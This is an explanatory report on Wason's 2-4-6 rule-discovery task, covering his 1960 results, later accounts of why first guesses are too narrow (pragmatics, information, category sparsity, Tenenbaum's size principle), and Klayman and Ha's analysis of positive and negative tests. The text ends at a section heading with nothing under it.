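# The 2-4-6 task: confirmation bias, premature confidence and the choice of informative tests

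## The 2-4-6 task and what Wason found in 1960

The 2-4-6 task is a laboratory problem in which a person tries to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, called triples. The person proposes triples and is told whether each one fits the rule. Peter Wason, a psychologist at University College London, published the task in 1960. Psychologists still use it to study hypothesis testing, which is how people gather evidence about an idea they already have and decide when they have enough. The hidden rule is simple, any three numbers in increasing order, but most people announce a narrower one, such as "numbers that go up by two", after proposing a handful of triples that all fit.

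The task has become a standard illustration of confirmation bias, a loose term for favouring a belief one already holds when seeking, weighing or recalling evidence. Psychologists disagree about whether it illustrates this bias, and much of the disagreement is about exactly what Wason asked participants to do and how he scored their responses.

### The task as a participant meets it

In the experiment reported in Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, each student sat alone with the experimenter and a record sheet with the numbers 2, 4, 6 at the top. Wason told the student that these numbers conformed to a simple rule he had in mind. The rule concerned a relation between any three numbers, not their absolute size, so it could not be "all numbers above 50". The student had to write down further triples, with a reason for choosing each, and after every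 triple Wason said whether it conformed. There was no time limit, but the student was to use as few triples as possible.

Wason also reminded the student that the aim was to find the rule itself, not just numbers that conformed to it. The student was to write down the rule only when "highly confident" of having discovered it. This report calls that step the announcement. It calls the hidden rule the target rule, and whatever rule the student believes or is considering at a given time the hypothesis. If an announcement was wrong, Wason said so and asked the student to carry on. A session ended when the student announced the right rule, gave up, or reached 45 minutes.

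The instructions gave students a reason to stop early, since they had to keep the number of triples down, and a reason to continue, since they had to be highly confident before announcing a rule. There was no penalty for a wrong announcement, which may help explain why some students made several.

### Why the obvious guesses all earn a yes

A condition is sufficient for a rule when every triple that meets the condition also fits the rule. It is necessary when every triple that fits the rule meets the condition. "Goes up by two" is sufficient for Wason's rule, because any three numbers that go up by two are in increasing order. It is not necessary, because 1-4-9 is also in increasing order. A correct answer must be both sufficient and necessary, so that it covers all the triples that fit the rule and no others.

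Wason chose his target rule, numbers in increasing order, so that the guesses 2-4-6 suggests would be sufficient but not necessary for it. Consecutive even numbers go up by two, numbers that go up by two rise in equal steps, and numbers that rise in equal steps are in increasing order. Someone who holds any of these guesses and proposes only triples that fit it will therefore hear yes every time. They could continue indefinitely, since infinitely many triples go up by two.

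Wason gave a medical parallel. Suppose researchers suspect that a shortage of some substance in the blood is uniquely associated with a certain symptom, and they find that the symptom appears whenever they induce the shortage. This shows that the shortage is enough to produce the symptom, but not that the symptom is a reliable sign of the shortage, because people without the shortage may also have the symptom and nobody has checked them.

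Wason modelled his task directly on experiments that Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin described in *A Study of Thinking* (1956). In one of them, participants saw 81 cards that differed in the shape, colour and number of the figures and in the number of borders. They picked cards one at a time to find out which feature or combination of features defined a "concept". One common approach, which Bruner and his colleagues called successive scanning, was to pick cards that agreed with a single hypothesis and change it only when a card came back negative. McKenzie's chapter *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation* reports that Bruner's group found this inefficient but were impressed by how well people adapted to the task, using more sophisticated strategies when its demands were lighter. Wason was more pessimistic. If the concept is "red figures", which covers 27 of the cards, a participant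 can wrongly settle on "red circles", which covers nine, by picking only red circles and being told yes each time. This mistake may be rare with the cards, because the red squares and red crosses are in plain view as a reminder and the red circles soon run out. In Wason's task, participants have no display to remind them and no fixed set of examples to exhaust, so they have to think up every piece of evidence themselves.

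Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, later distinguished two kinds of test a participant can choose. A positive test is a triple that should fit the target rule if the hypothesis is right, and a negative test is a triple that should not. For someone who believes the rule is "goes up by two", 6-8-10 is a positive test and 2-4-7 is a negative one. A no to a positive test would show that meeting the hypothesis is not sufficient to fit the target rule, and a yes to a negative test would show that it is not necessary. When the target rule covers every triple that meets the hypothesis and others besides, as it does for "goes up by two", only a negative test can produce a falsification, an answer that contradicts the hypothesis and so shows it to be wrong. Other relations between the hypothesis and the target rule give other results, but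 Klayman and Ha say Wason built this one into the task deliberately.

### What the 29 students did

The participants were 29 psychology undergraduates, 17 men and 12 women. Six gave the right rule at their first announcement. Thirteen made one wrong announcement, nine made two or more, and one never announced a rule. Of the thirteen, ten were right at their next attempt and three made no further announcement. So 16 of the 29 had given the right rule by their second announcement.

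The most common first error by far was "increasing intervals of two". Other students announced consecutive even numbers, multiples of the first number (as in 5-10-15), or equal steps of any size. A few rules came up only once, including "numbers which add up to twelve". That rule fits 2-4-6 but is not sufficient for the target rule, since 6-4-2 also adds up to twelve but is in descending order. Nearly all the wrong rules were sufficient, as Wason had intended.

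Students whose first announcement was correct had proposed 8.0 triples on average before making it, against 3.68 for the 22 students whose first announcement was wrong. At least one of those 22 announced a rule after a single triple. In 18 of the 22 cases, the reason the student had written beside the first triple reappeared as at least part of the announced rule, so for most of these students, testing triples had done little to change their initial idea.

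To measure how people had tested their ideas, Wason compared each written reason with the triple it accompanied and all later triples before the announcement. He counted a triple as compatible if it fit the reason and incompatible if it did not. The ratio of incompatible to compatible cases averaged 1.79 among the six people whose first announcement was correct and 0.24 among the 22 whose first announcement was wrong. Fifteen of those 22 had no incompatible triples.

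The gap is large, though the index exaggerates it somewhat. A triple nearly always agrees with its own reason, and these automatic agreements weigh more heavily in a short session. If each triple agrees with its own reason, a student who proposes four can score at most 1.5, however often the reasons change, while a student who proposes eight can reach 3.5. Part of the difference between 1.79 and 0.24 therefore repeats the difference in the number of triples proposed, eight against fewer than four. Short sessions explain the fifteen students with no incompatible triple less well, since even a student who proposes only two triples can make one of them incompatible.

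### Two students at work

Wason printed six of the records, with the students' reasons. The first is from a 25-year-old woman in her third year, who found the rule in nine minutes. She began with 12-24-36, because the last digits were even and went up in twos. Then she tried 8-10-12 as "even numbers increasing in two's" and 2-6-10 as even numbers increasing in fours. All three conformed, and the third ruled out any rule that required steps of two. Her next triple, 6-4-2, was even numbers decreasing in twos, and it was the only one in her session that did not conform. She then wrote 2-6-8 and 8-54-98, with the reason "even numbers ascending". Both conformed, which ruled out any rule that required equal steps. Finally, she tried triples that were not all even, 1-17-23, 1-18-23 and 1-2-3, and announced "ascending numbers".

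All nine of her triples agree with the reasons she wrote beside them, and she offered none as a counterexample. But she kept changing her reason. Her triple 1-17-23 fit her new idea, "ascending numbers", and broke her old one, "even numbers ascending", so the answer "yes" ruled out the old one. Farris and Revlin (1989), in *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, proposed that people often work this way. They temporarily suppose that their hypothesis is false and propose a triple that agrees with a rival. If she was doing this, counting the triples that agree with their stated reasons would wrongly class her as only seeking confirmation. Wason's index avoids this mistake because it also compares each triple with earlier reasons. It does not show whether a student meant to refute the earlier idea or had merely thought of another.

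The fifth record is from a 19-year-old woman in her first year. She proposed 1-3-5, 16-18-20 and 99-101-103, each time to check a progression of two, and deliberately varied the size of the numbers and whether they were odd or even. After three yeses, she announced that the rule was a progression of adding two, and said the numbers could hardly have any other connection, unless a very remote one. When told this was wrong, she tried 1-5-9 and announced that the middle number is the mean of the other two, which was also wrong. She then proposed 6-10-14, 7-11-15 and 2-25-48, the last two "to test this theory", and announced that the difference between the first two numbers, added to the second, gives the third.

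This rule is the same as the previous one for any triple of numbers. If the middle number is the mean of the outer two, the two steps are equal, so adding the first step to the second number gives the third. She had changed the wording and apparently believed she had changed the rule. She tried a few more triples, including 12-9-8, and gave up at 45 minutes.

Other students did this too. Three made successive announcements that repeated one rule in different terms, and three more, on hearing that a rule was wrong, reworded it before trying another triple. One man announced "an ascending series" with "regular step intervals", then replaced it with a long sentence about a second number chosen arbitrarily above the first and a third number larger than the second by the same amount. Another student, who had announced a basic number, its double and its triple, tried five more triples of that kind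 and then announced that the second number is double the first and two-thirds of the third. Wason compared this to magical thinking, in which people assume that a failed spell was mispronounced. In over half of the cases, the first triple a student tried after Wason rejected a rule still fit that rule.

It would be easy to conclude that the successful students had a different way of thinking from the start, but two of the other records tell against that. A man of 25 who was right at his first announcement and a woman of 19 who was not began with the same three triples: 8-10-12, 14-16-18 and 20-22-24. Both then moved to odd numbers two apart, he with 3-5-7 and she with 1-3-5. At that point she announced that each number is two more than the last. He went on to 1-2-3, 3-2-1, 2-4-8, 2-2-4, 6-4-2 and 1-9-112, and then announced any ascending series of different numbers. Up to the fourth triple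 there is nothing in their choices to tell them apart. (She did get there in the end, after 17 minutes and four wrong announcements.)

### Negative instances are not negative tests

Wason also counted negative instances, his term for triples that break the target rule and so receive a no. They made up 0.21 of the triples from students whose first announcement was right and 0.04 of those from students whose first announcement was wrong. Among students making a second announcement, the figures were 0.38 for those who were now right and 0.09 for those who were wrong again. Negative instances are easy to confuse with negative tests, but they are defined by the target rule, which the participant does not know, while negative tests are defined by the participant's own hypothesis.

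| Triple | Hypothesis at the time | Kind of test | Answer | Effect on the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | goes up by two | positive | yes | survives |
| 6-4-2 | goes up by two | negative | no (a negative instance) | survives |
| 2-4-7 | goes up by two | negative | yes | falsified |
| 12-8-4 | neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount | positive | no (a negative instance) | falsified |

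The second row misleads people. A student who believes the rule is "goes up by two" and proposes 6-4-2 hears "no", as expected, and has no reason to drop the hypothesis. Wason pointed out that only a triple that fits the target rule but breaks the hypothesis, such as 2-4-7, can disprove a sufficient rule. For the same reason, 12-9-8 didn't help the student who gave up. It breaks both her rule and Wason's, so the "no" agreed with what she already believed.

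The last row comes from the fourth record, in which a young woman began with 8-10-12. By then she had announced the rule that the difference between neighbouring numbers is the same. The descending triple 12-8-4 fits that rule because its steps are equal, so it was a positive test, and the answer "no" showed that her rule was too broad. She then narrowed it to adding the same number each time.

The successful students collected more noes, even though a no to a triple like 6-4-2 refutes nothing they were likely to believe. Wason found that the share of negative instances rose and fell with his index of incompatible triples (a rank correlation of 0.72). People who departed from their earlier reasons more often were bound to step outside the target rule now and then, and so get a no. A descending triple may also help by drawing attention to order, but the 1960 figures cannot separate the two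 effects.

### Enumeration, elimination and the explanations Wason considered

Wason described the results using an old distinction from the philosophy of science, between enumerative and eliminative induction. Enumerative induction, which Francis Bacon called induction by simple enumeration, means collecting cases that agree with a generalisation until one feels entitled to believe it. Eliminative induction means rejecting generalisations that the evidence contradicts and provisionally keeping the rest. One contrary case refutes a general rule, but no number of agreeing cases proves it. Karl Popper had built his account of science on this asymmetry, and the English edition of his *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* had appeared the year before. Wason called his task a miniature scientific problem, in which proposing a triple corresponds to doing an experiment and announcing a wrong rule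 corresponds to drawing a conclusion from uncontrolled data. He concluded that very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs when the situation does not look scientific.

Wason considered other explanations. The thirteen students who made a single wrong announcement might have wanted to get out of the room. He thought this unlikely, because they seemed highly motivated and were considerably surprised to learn that they were wrong. Their surprise is also the main evidence that they believed what they announced, since he did not measure confidence separately. They might also have assumed that only one rule could fit 2-4-6, just as number-series puzzles in intelligence tests are supposed to have one correct continuation. He took this idea more seriously, and the ten who were right at their next announcement give it some support. Hearing "wrong" once was enough to make them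 look for alternatives, so they had not been held back by a lack of ability. Wason also granted that students might have been reluctant to consider so trivial a rule, but he replied that he was interested in the way of testing that made the rule hard to reach, not in the failure to name it.

The nine students who were wrong at least twice had already learned that there could be more than one rule and that announcing a wrong one would not end the task. Wason thought that either they did not know how to try to refute a rule, or they knew but found it simpler to get a straight answer from the experimenter. He called the second possibility rather remote because elimination is easy, requiring only a triple that resembles the earlier successes but breaks the rule under test. This argument seems weak, since announcing was even easier and settled the question outright. *Peter Wason (1924–2003)* (2003),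 an obituary by his former doctoral students Evans and Johnson-Laird, describes better evidence from a 1968 follow-up, in which Wason asked people who had announced a wrong rule how they could find out if they were wrong. Most replied that they would go on producing triples that agreed with their hypothesis, which fits the first explanation much better than the second.

Evans and Johnson-Laird also report that critics attacked the task almost at once. N. E. Wetherick argued in 1962 that it tricked and misled the participants. Wason felt misunderstood, and replied in 1968 that the point had always been how people behaved once confirming evidence had supported their hypotheses, not whether they discovered the rule. The phrase "confirmation bias" does not occur in the 1960 paper but later became the usual label. Klayman and Ha objected to it because people may mostly choose cases they expect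 to fit without any wish to protect a belief. They called this habit a positive test strategy. Wason's records are good evidence of the habit but much weaker evidence that participants wanted to protect their beliefs.

### How far 29 students can carry the result

The sample was small and consisted only of psychology undergraduates, who all worked with the same target rule and starting triple. The findings about the successful group, including the average of 8.0 triples and the ratio of 1.79, are based on six people. Four of the six were in their second year and two in their third, while none of the eleven first-year students gave the right rule on the first attempt. With groups this small, that difference may be due to chance. Wason found no difference between men and women or between students with arts and science backgrounds, but with six successes he was unlikely to detect one unless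 it was very large.

Six of Wason's 29 participants (21 per cent) got the rule right at their first announcement, and later papers report a similar rate. Gale and Ball (2005), in *Contrast-Class Cues and Dual Goal Facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 Task*, give about 20 per cent as the usual rate. Branchini, Bianchi and Burro (2025), in *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task*, arrive at the same figure from six studies published between 1960 and 2005, including Wason's. This rate applies to the standard form of the task; people succeed far more often when asked to find two complementary rules.

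The evidence is less settled on how readily people recover from a first mistake. Sixteen of Wason's 29 students (55 per cent) had found the rule by their second announcement. Branchini and colleagues allowed three announcements, but only about 37 per cent of the 60 people in their untrained group found the rule.

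## Why the first guess is too narrow

Most of Wason's students who announced a wrong rule gave some version of the idea they had written beside their first triple. That idea must have come from 2-4-6, the only evidence they had at that point. But 2-4-6 fits an enormous number of rules, including the right one, so the triple alone doesn't explain why people start with "even numbers going up by two" and hardly ever with "increasing".

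One explanation is that people assume the experimenter chose 2-4-6 because its features matter. Another concerns which features of an example people carry over into a guess. A third, statistical explanation is that a narrow rule accounts for a neat example better than a broad rule does. These explanations are more similar than they seem.

### An example that somebody chose

In his 1962 attack on the task, Wetherick argued, as Gale and Ball summarise him, that the starting triple itself leads people to form an overly restricted hypothesis. Forty years later, Van der Henst, Rossi and Schroyens proposed a theory of why this would happen and reported an experiment in *When Participants Are Not Misled They Are Not so Bad After All*.

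The theory comes from pragmatics, the study of how listeners work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that speakers normally cooperate by following certain maxims, one of which is to give no more information than the purpose requires. Someone who illustrates "any three increasing numbers" with 2-4-6 breaks this maxim, because the numbers are also even and equally spaced, which has nothing to do with the rule. A cooperative speaker would pick an example like 3-11-12.

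Van der Henst and colleagues rely mainly on Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's relevance theory, which developed from Grice's ideas. In this theory, a person who deliberately communicates something implicitly promises that it is worth the listener's effort, which is not true of information found by accident. The listener considers interpretations in the order they come to mind and stops when one seems relevant enough. With 2-4-6, "even" and "up by two" come to mind first. The participant need not believe that the rule is exactly one of these, only that they are clues to it.

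The target rule, that the numbers increase, may also mislead people. Volunteers in a reasoning experiment expect to show how well they reason, so they may be reluctant to guess such an ordinary rule. Wason considered this reluctance in 1960 and thought it irrelevant.

To test the theory, Van der Henst and colleagues kept the same starting triple and target rule but changed where the triple seemed to come from. They recruited 58 psychology students at the University of Caen and gave 29 of them the standard task. The other 29 first sat at a screen that looked like a fruit machine (the researchers call it a "jackpot") and were told that it generated three numbers at random. They played it five times without knowing what it was for. The experimenter then explained the rule-discovery task, asked them to play one last time and promised to say whether the result fitted the rule. The researchers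 had rigged this play to produce 2-4-6, and the experimenter said that it fitted. From then on the students made up their own triples, as in the standard task.

In the standard group, 24 per cent gave the right rule at their first announcement, close to Wason's 21 per cent. In the jackpot group, 55 per cent did, and 83 per cent had it within two announcements. Everyone in the jackpot group eventually found the rule, while five people in the standard group never did.

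The jackpot students also tested more widely. Those who eventually succeeded proposed 8.15 triples per announced rule, against 6.11 for the successful students in the standard group. Of their triples, 29 per cent rose by unequal steps and 25 per cent received a no, against 18 and 17 per cent in the standard group. This comparison probably understates the difference, because it leaves out the five students who failed, whose proposals were the least varied of all (2 per cent with unequal steps).

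With 29 people in each group, the 31-point gap in first announcements is real but imprecise, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 7 to 55 points. The jackpot students had also watched five random triples before they started, unlike the other group. Most random triples have no tidy pattern, so seeing a few may remind people how varied triples can be, regardless of who picked 2-4-6. To separate the two explanations, the study would have needed a third group that played the machine and then received 2-4-6 from the experimenter. It also reports announcements and tested triples, not the students' first ideas, so it gives only indirect evidence about the first guess.

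The second experiment was meant to make the target rule more relevant. At the University of Leuven, 120 psychology students did the task on computers in groups of ten to twenty, and each could announce a rule only once. For 58 of them, the triple appeared in a story about a garage owner, Mr Jansens, who takes on an inexperienced salesman, Bert, for three months and will hire him only if his sales follow a certain rule. Bert sells 2 cars, then 4, then 6, and Mr Jansens says he is delighted. In this group 29.3 per cent found the rule, compared with 3.2 per cent (two of 62) of those given plain numbers.

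The contrast is striking, but it seems weaker evidence for the pragmatic account than the jackpot result. The story makes "sales must go up" an acceptable answer, but it also suggests that answer to anyone who knows what a garage owner wants, even if they pay little attention to the numbers. Something about the setting also lowered performance generally, since 3.2 per cent is far below the usual 20 and both groups proposed very few triples, on average 2.45 in the plain-number group and 3.73 in the story group.

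### What people keep from the triple

The pragmatic account explains why people trust the salient features of 2-4-6, but it explains less about what makes a feature salient. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater suggested in 1994 that people build a hypothesis from the features that the available triples share, but only a few of the many features of 2-4-6 appear in people's guesses.

Cherubini, Castelvecchio and Cherubini (2005), in *Generation of hypotheses in Wason's 2-4-6 task*, proposed that people estimate how much information each regularity carries and try to keep as much of that information as possible. A regularity carries more information the more triples it excludes. The regularity "all three numbers are even" excludes about seven in every eight triples. "The numbers go up by two" excludes almost all triples, because the first number determines the other two.

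In the first experiment, people saw two starting triples. Regularities in the relations between the numbers carried a lot of information and affected people's first hypotheses more than regularities in the numbers themselves, which carried little. Gale and Ball give the example of people who see 2-4-6 and 3-5-7 and prefer "ascending by two" to "ascending", although both rules describe the triples equally well. The second experiment extended the result to the usual version of the task, which has one starting triple.

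The third experiment tested a rival idea from research on analogy. Dedre Gentner had argued that higher-order relations, which are relations between relations, matter most when people generate hypotheses. "The two steps are the same size" is a higher-order relation because it compares two relations between numbers, such as "the second number is larger than the first." Cherubini and colleagues found that higher-order relations made a difference in this task only when they added information.

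This explanation fits the most common wrong answers well, but Cherubini and colleagues point out that it is incomplete. People treat some regularities as arbitrary and ignore them, even though they carry a lot of information. An extreme example is the rule "2, 4 and 6, in that order, and nothing else", which preserves everything in the triple but which nobody guesses. Cherubini and colleagues end by asking what formal property separates the arbitrary regularities from the rest, and leave the question open.

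How a triple is presented also affects which regularities people notice. *Graphical representation fosters discovery in the 2-4-6 task* (2008) reports two experiments in which some participants worked with a graphical representation of the triples. These participants found the rule more often than a control group, and their hypotheses stuck less closely to the algebraic pattern that 2-4-6 suggests. The digits look like the start of a times table, whereas plotting them as points shows a rising line.

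### Why good categories tend to be small

A partial answer to the question about arbitrary regularities comes from research on categories. Navarro and Perfors (2011), in *Hypothesis generation, sparse categories, and the positive test strategy*, start from the principle of family resemblance, which the psychologist Eleanor Rosch had observed in everyday categories: the members of a good category resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders. They measure the goodness of a category as a difference between two averages:

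goodness = average similarity between members − average similarity between members and non-members

From this they derive that the best categories are usually small. The argument requires only that some pairs of things are more alike than others. Among the digits from 0 to 9, for example, a category of three digits contains three pairs, and their average similarity can easily be very high or very low. A category of seven digits contains 21 pairs, and their average similarity is rarely far from the overall mean. So small categories vary a lot in goodness, while nearly all large ones are mediocre.

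Navarro and Perfors give 2, 4 and 6 as an example of a good category, and 0, 2 and 7 as an example of a bad one. In both cases, the other seven digits make a poor category. Removing 2, 4 and 6, for example, leaves the five odd digits plus 0 and 8. Someone who can remember only a limited number of categories, and who keeps the best, will end up with mostly small ones.

The derivation treats similarities as independent, which real similarities are not, so Navarro and Perfors checked it against people's judgments of how similar things are. They used the ten digits, 15 kinship terms and 16 countries, and computed the goodness of every possible category in each set, including 32,768 categories for the kinship terms. When they kept every kinship category with a goodness above zero, they found no preference for small ones, and the average category covered 7.58 of the 15 terms, about half. As they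 raised this cutoff, the large categories dropped out. The digits and countries showed the same pattern.

In *Confirmation bias is rational when hypotheses are sparse*, Perfors and Navarro (2009) asked 16 people to list all the rules they could think of that pick out numbers between 1 and 1,000. The participants listed 70 different rules, such as primes, perfect squares and multiples of a given number. Every narrow rule has a broad counterpart, such as "not a perfect square", so narrow rules don't logically outnumber broad ones. Perfors and Navarro suggest that the broad counterparts come to mind less readily because they take longer to express. For "not a perfect square", a person has to represent the squares and then negate them.

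It is less clear how much of this carries over to Wason's task. The example with 2, 4 and 6 does not apply directly, because there each digit is a member of a category, while in Wason's task each member is a whole triple that fits the rule. The argument should still apply, since 3-5-7 and 8-10-12 look more alike than 1-2-19 and 5-17-18 do, but the similarity data do not cover triples. "Increasing" is also a fairly narrow rule, because only about one triple in seven is in increasing order. A general preference for small categories explains why people don't guess "not descending", but it explains why they choose "up by two" over "increasing" only if the preference gets stronger as the categories get smaller.

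### The size principle

Such a preference follows from probability theory if people assume that examples are chosen at random from those that fit the rule. Tenenbaum worked this out with a simpler game in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*. A computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects the others. The player sees a few of the accepted numbers, chosen at random, and judges which other numbers the program would accept.

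Tenenbaum's model of the player has three parts:

- The prior is how probable each rule seems before any examples. It is where people's sense of what is natural comes in: "powers of two" has a much higher prior than "powers of two, except 32".
- The likelihood is the probability of getting these particular examples if the rule is true. When someone draws an example at random from the cases that fit a rule, each case has a chance of 1/size, where size is the number of cases that fit. For n examples drawn independently, the likelihood is (1/size)ⁿ. If any example breaks the rule, the likelihood is zero.
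- The posterior is how probable the rule is once the examples are in. Bayes' rule gives it: multiply each rule's prior by its likelihood, then rescale the results so that they add up to one.

The likelihood favours narrow rules. Among rules that fit the examples, one that covers fewer cases was more likely to produce them, and this advantage multiplies with each new example. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle. Nelson, Tenenbaum and Movellan, in *Active inference in concept learning*, illustrate it with the numbers 60, 80, 10 and 30. These fit both "multiples of 5" and "multiples of 10", but they are much better examples of multiples of 10. Up to 100, there are twice as many multiples of 5 as multiples of 10, so each number favours the narrower rule by two to one, and all four together favour it by sixteen to one. If the rule were "multiples of 5", it would be odd that no number ending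 in 5 had come up.

In Tenenbaum's experiment, eight people played the game by rating how likely it was that each of 30 numbers belonged with the examples. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated the powers of two near one and everything else near zero. After seeing 60, 80, 10 and 30, they did the same with the multiples of ten. Tenenbaum's model accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in the ratings. A version without the size principle accounted for 74 per cent, and a version that always picked the narrowest fitting rule accounted for 47 per cent. The sample was tiny, but a separate experiment on word learning gave a similar result. People who saw three dalmatians labelled with a made-up word applied the word to dalmatians, whereas a single example left its meaning much more open.

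When Tenenbaum's players saw only one number, such as 16, they gave most numbers similar ratings, a little higher for numbers that resembled 16, rather than jumping to a narrow rule. Wason's students also began with a single example but were far more definite. This difference seems to count against applying the same explanation to 2-4-6, but it may arise because a triple has much more structure than a number. The rules that fit 2-4-6 differ enormously in size, so one example can be enough to separate them, whereas many of the rules that fit 16 are of similar size.

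### Five rules and one triple

The effect can be large. Suppose, for example, that the numbers run from 1 to 20, which gives 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 possible triples. Suppose also that a person considers just five rules, all of which fit 2-4-6, and thinks them equally likely at the start.

The triple's effect on these beliefs depends on how the person thinks it was chosen. Under strong sampling, someone draws the example from the cases that fit the rule. Under weak sampling, someone picks a case without regard to the rule and then finds out whether it fits. A yes under weak sampling eliminates the rules that the triple breaks but leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

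| Rule | Triples that fit | Probability after 2-4-6, strong sampling | Probability after 2-4-6, weak sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consecutive even numbers, increasing | 8 | 62% | 20% |
| Increasing by 2 | 16 | 31% | 20% |
| Increasing in equal steps | 90 | 5.5% | 20% |
| Three even numbers, any order | 1,000 | 0.5% | 20% |
| Any increasing numbers | 1,140 | 0.4% | 20% |

Under strong sampling, the chance of drawing 2-4-6 is one divided by the number of triples that fit the rule. That chance is 1 in 8 if the rule is "consecutive even numbers" and 1 in 1,140 if it is "any increasing numbers". Seeing 2-4-6 therefore favours the first rule by a factor of 142.5, and a person would have to think "any increasing numbers" 142.5 times as likely beforehand to find the two rules equally likely afterwards. A wider range of numbers favours the first rule even more. With numbers up to 100, the probability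 of the right rule falls to about 0.02 per cent.

Suppose the experimenter then draws a second example from the rule, and it is 10-12-14. "Consecutive even numbers" rises to about 79 per cent and "increasing by 2" falls to 20, with less than 1 per cent left for the other three together. (In Wason's task the later triples come from the participant, and a yes to a triple that one has picked oneself is a different kind of evidence.)

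The number of triples that fit a rule also determines how much information the rule carries. A rule that only 8 triples fit cuts the 8,000 possibilities in half about ten times, so it carries about 10 bits of information. "Increasing by 2" carries about 9 bits, "three even numbers" 3, and "any increasing numbers" 2.8. By this measure, someone who keeps as much information as possible, as Cherubini and colleagues propose, will rank the five rules exactly as the size principle does.

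The two ideas also share a weakness. If the rule "2-4-6 and nothing else" is added to the list with the same prior as the others, it gets 83 per cent of the probability, because 2-4-6 is the only example it could have produced. Only a low prior would keep its probability low. The size principle therefore needs to be combined with something like family resemblance, or ease of expression, to determine which rules are worth considering.

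Equal priors are also a simplification in another way. The calculation ranks "consecutive even numbers" above "increasing by 2", but "increasing by 2" was by far the most common wrong announcement in Wason's experiment. This is partly because students had usually tested an odd triple such as 3-5-7 before announcing a rule, which eliminates "consecutive even numbers". It may also be because Wason had told them to look for a relation between the numbers, and evenness is a property of each number separately.

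### Do people care where an example came from?

The jackpot machine was meant to turn strong sampling into weak sampling. If 2-4-6 came up by chance and happened to fit the rule, its neatness is no evidence of what the rule is, and "any increasing numbers" should be as good a candidate as any other. The car-sales story instead changed the prior, by making it natural to expect a rule about increasing numbers.

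Research on other tasks suggests that people take the source of their evidence into account, though unevenly. Voorspoels, Navarro and colleagues (2015), in *How do people learn from negative evidence?*, studied arguments about unfamiliar properties. For example, participants learned that Mozart's music elicits alpha waves in the brain and judged whether Bach's does too. Adding that Metallica's music does not elicit them made participants more confident about Bach, although a negative case normally makes people less willing to generalise. The increase makes sense if whoever chose the facts mentioned Metallica to show where the property stops. In the third experiment, the effect persisted when participants believed that a helpful communicator had chosen the facts, and disappeared when they believed that the facts were a random selection. This resembles the pragmatic account of 2-4-6, although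 the task involves no numbers and no hidden rule to announce.

Other results are more mixed. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people obeyed the size principle more often when he made strong sampling explicit, but not consistently even then. Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, estimated each participant's sampling assumption and found that most people fell between strong and weak sampling, though individuals varied widely. The cover story about how the examples had arisen did not change their answers.

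Navarro and colleagues describe such in-between positions with a formula in which each example has some probability of being a strong sample and is otherwise a weak one. Even if a student at the jackpot machine thinks there is only one chance in ten that 2-4-6 was drawn from the rule rather than at random, the formula gives the five rules probabilities of roughly 61, 31, 6, 1 and 1 per cent, almost the same as under pure strong sampling. A random machine would produce 2-4-6 once in 8,000 plays, while the rule "consecutive even numbers" would produce it once in eight, so seeing this triple is a reason to doubt that it came up at random.

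Van der Henst and colleagues took it as obvious that their students did not know about the rigging. But some students may have wondered about it, which might partly explain why 13 of the 29 jackpot students still announced a wrong rule first. "Up by two" may also simply be the first rule that comes to mind, whatever people believe about the source of the triple. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

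### How far the narrow guess is a mistake

If Wason had drawn his example at random from the increasing triples between 1 and 20, it would have gone up by two about once in 71 draws and consisted of consecutive even numbers about once in 142. A helpful teacher illustrating the rule "increasing" would have avoided such a triple. So a person who takes 2-4-6 as a fair illustration of the rule is right to consider "up by two" much more likely than "increasing". That reasoning fails because Wason picked the triple to suggest rules that were too narrow. Van der Henst and colleagues seem justified in saying that being misled by it is not a sign of irrationality.

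It is harder to say whether people should have taken the example as fair. Wason never told his students how he had chosen the triple. A student who saw him as a teacher had good reason to trust it, more than one who saw him as a setter of puzzles. But even a thoroughly suspicious student, who gave each of the five rules a 20 per cent chance, would have had no reason to start with "increasing" rather than "up by two", only a reason to keep both in mind.

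These arguments therefore justify the first guess but fall well short of justifying its announcement. Even with complete trust in the experimenter, the leading rule in the example has a probability of only 62 per cent, and this would be lower if the list included more than five rules. Wason asked his students to be "highly confident" before they announced a rule, yet most announced a wrong one after only a few triples of their own. Gale and Ball make a related criticism of both the pragmatic and the information-based research. They say it clarifies where the first hypothesis comes from but doesn't address why people then fail to test it in a way that could prove it wrong.

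## What a positive or a negative test can reveal

Someone who has settled on "goes up by two" next has to choose triples to test it. What the answers can show depends on how this hypothesis relates to the target rule, which the person doesn't know. Klayman and Ha worked through the possibilities by treating both rules as sets. H contains all triples that fit the hypothesis, and T contains all triples that fit the target rule. The hypothesis is correct only if H and T are the same set. Its wording makes no difference, so a student of Wason's who merely rephrased a rejected rule still had the same H.

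### Which cases can refute a hypothesis

Every triple belongs to one of four groups:

- Positive hits are in both H and T. The hypothesis predicts a yes, and the answer is yes.
- False positives are in H but not in T. The hypothesis predicts a yes, but the answer is no.
- False negatives are in T but not in H. The hypothesis predicts a no, but the answer is yes.
- Negative hits are in neither set. The hypothesis predicts a no, and the answer is no.

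A positive test uses a triple from H, so it can produce a positive hit or a false positive. A negative test uses a triple from outside H, so it can produce a false negative or a negative hit. A single false positive (a failure of sufficiency) or false negative (a failure of necessity) refutes the hypothesis. Hits of either kind are ambiguous because they count in favour of the hypothesis but can also occur when it is wrong. They could prove it right only if the number of possible cases were finite and someone checked them all.

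Suppose again that the numbers run from 1 to 20. Of the 8,000 possible triples, 16 go up by two, and all 16 are also in increasing order. A person in Wason's task whose hypothesis is "numbers going up by two" therefore has no false positives to find, and no positive test can refute the hypothesis. But 1,124 of the other 7,984 triples, such as 2-4-7, are false negatives, so a negative test picked at random would refute it about one time in seven.

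### Five ways the sets can relate

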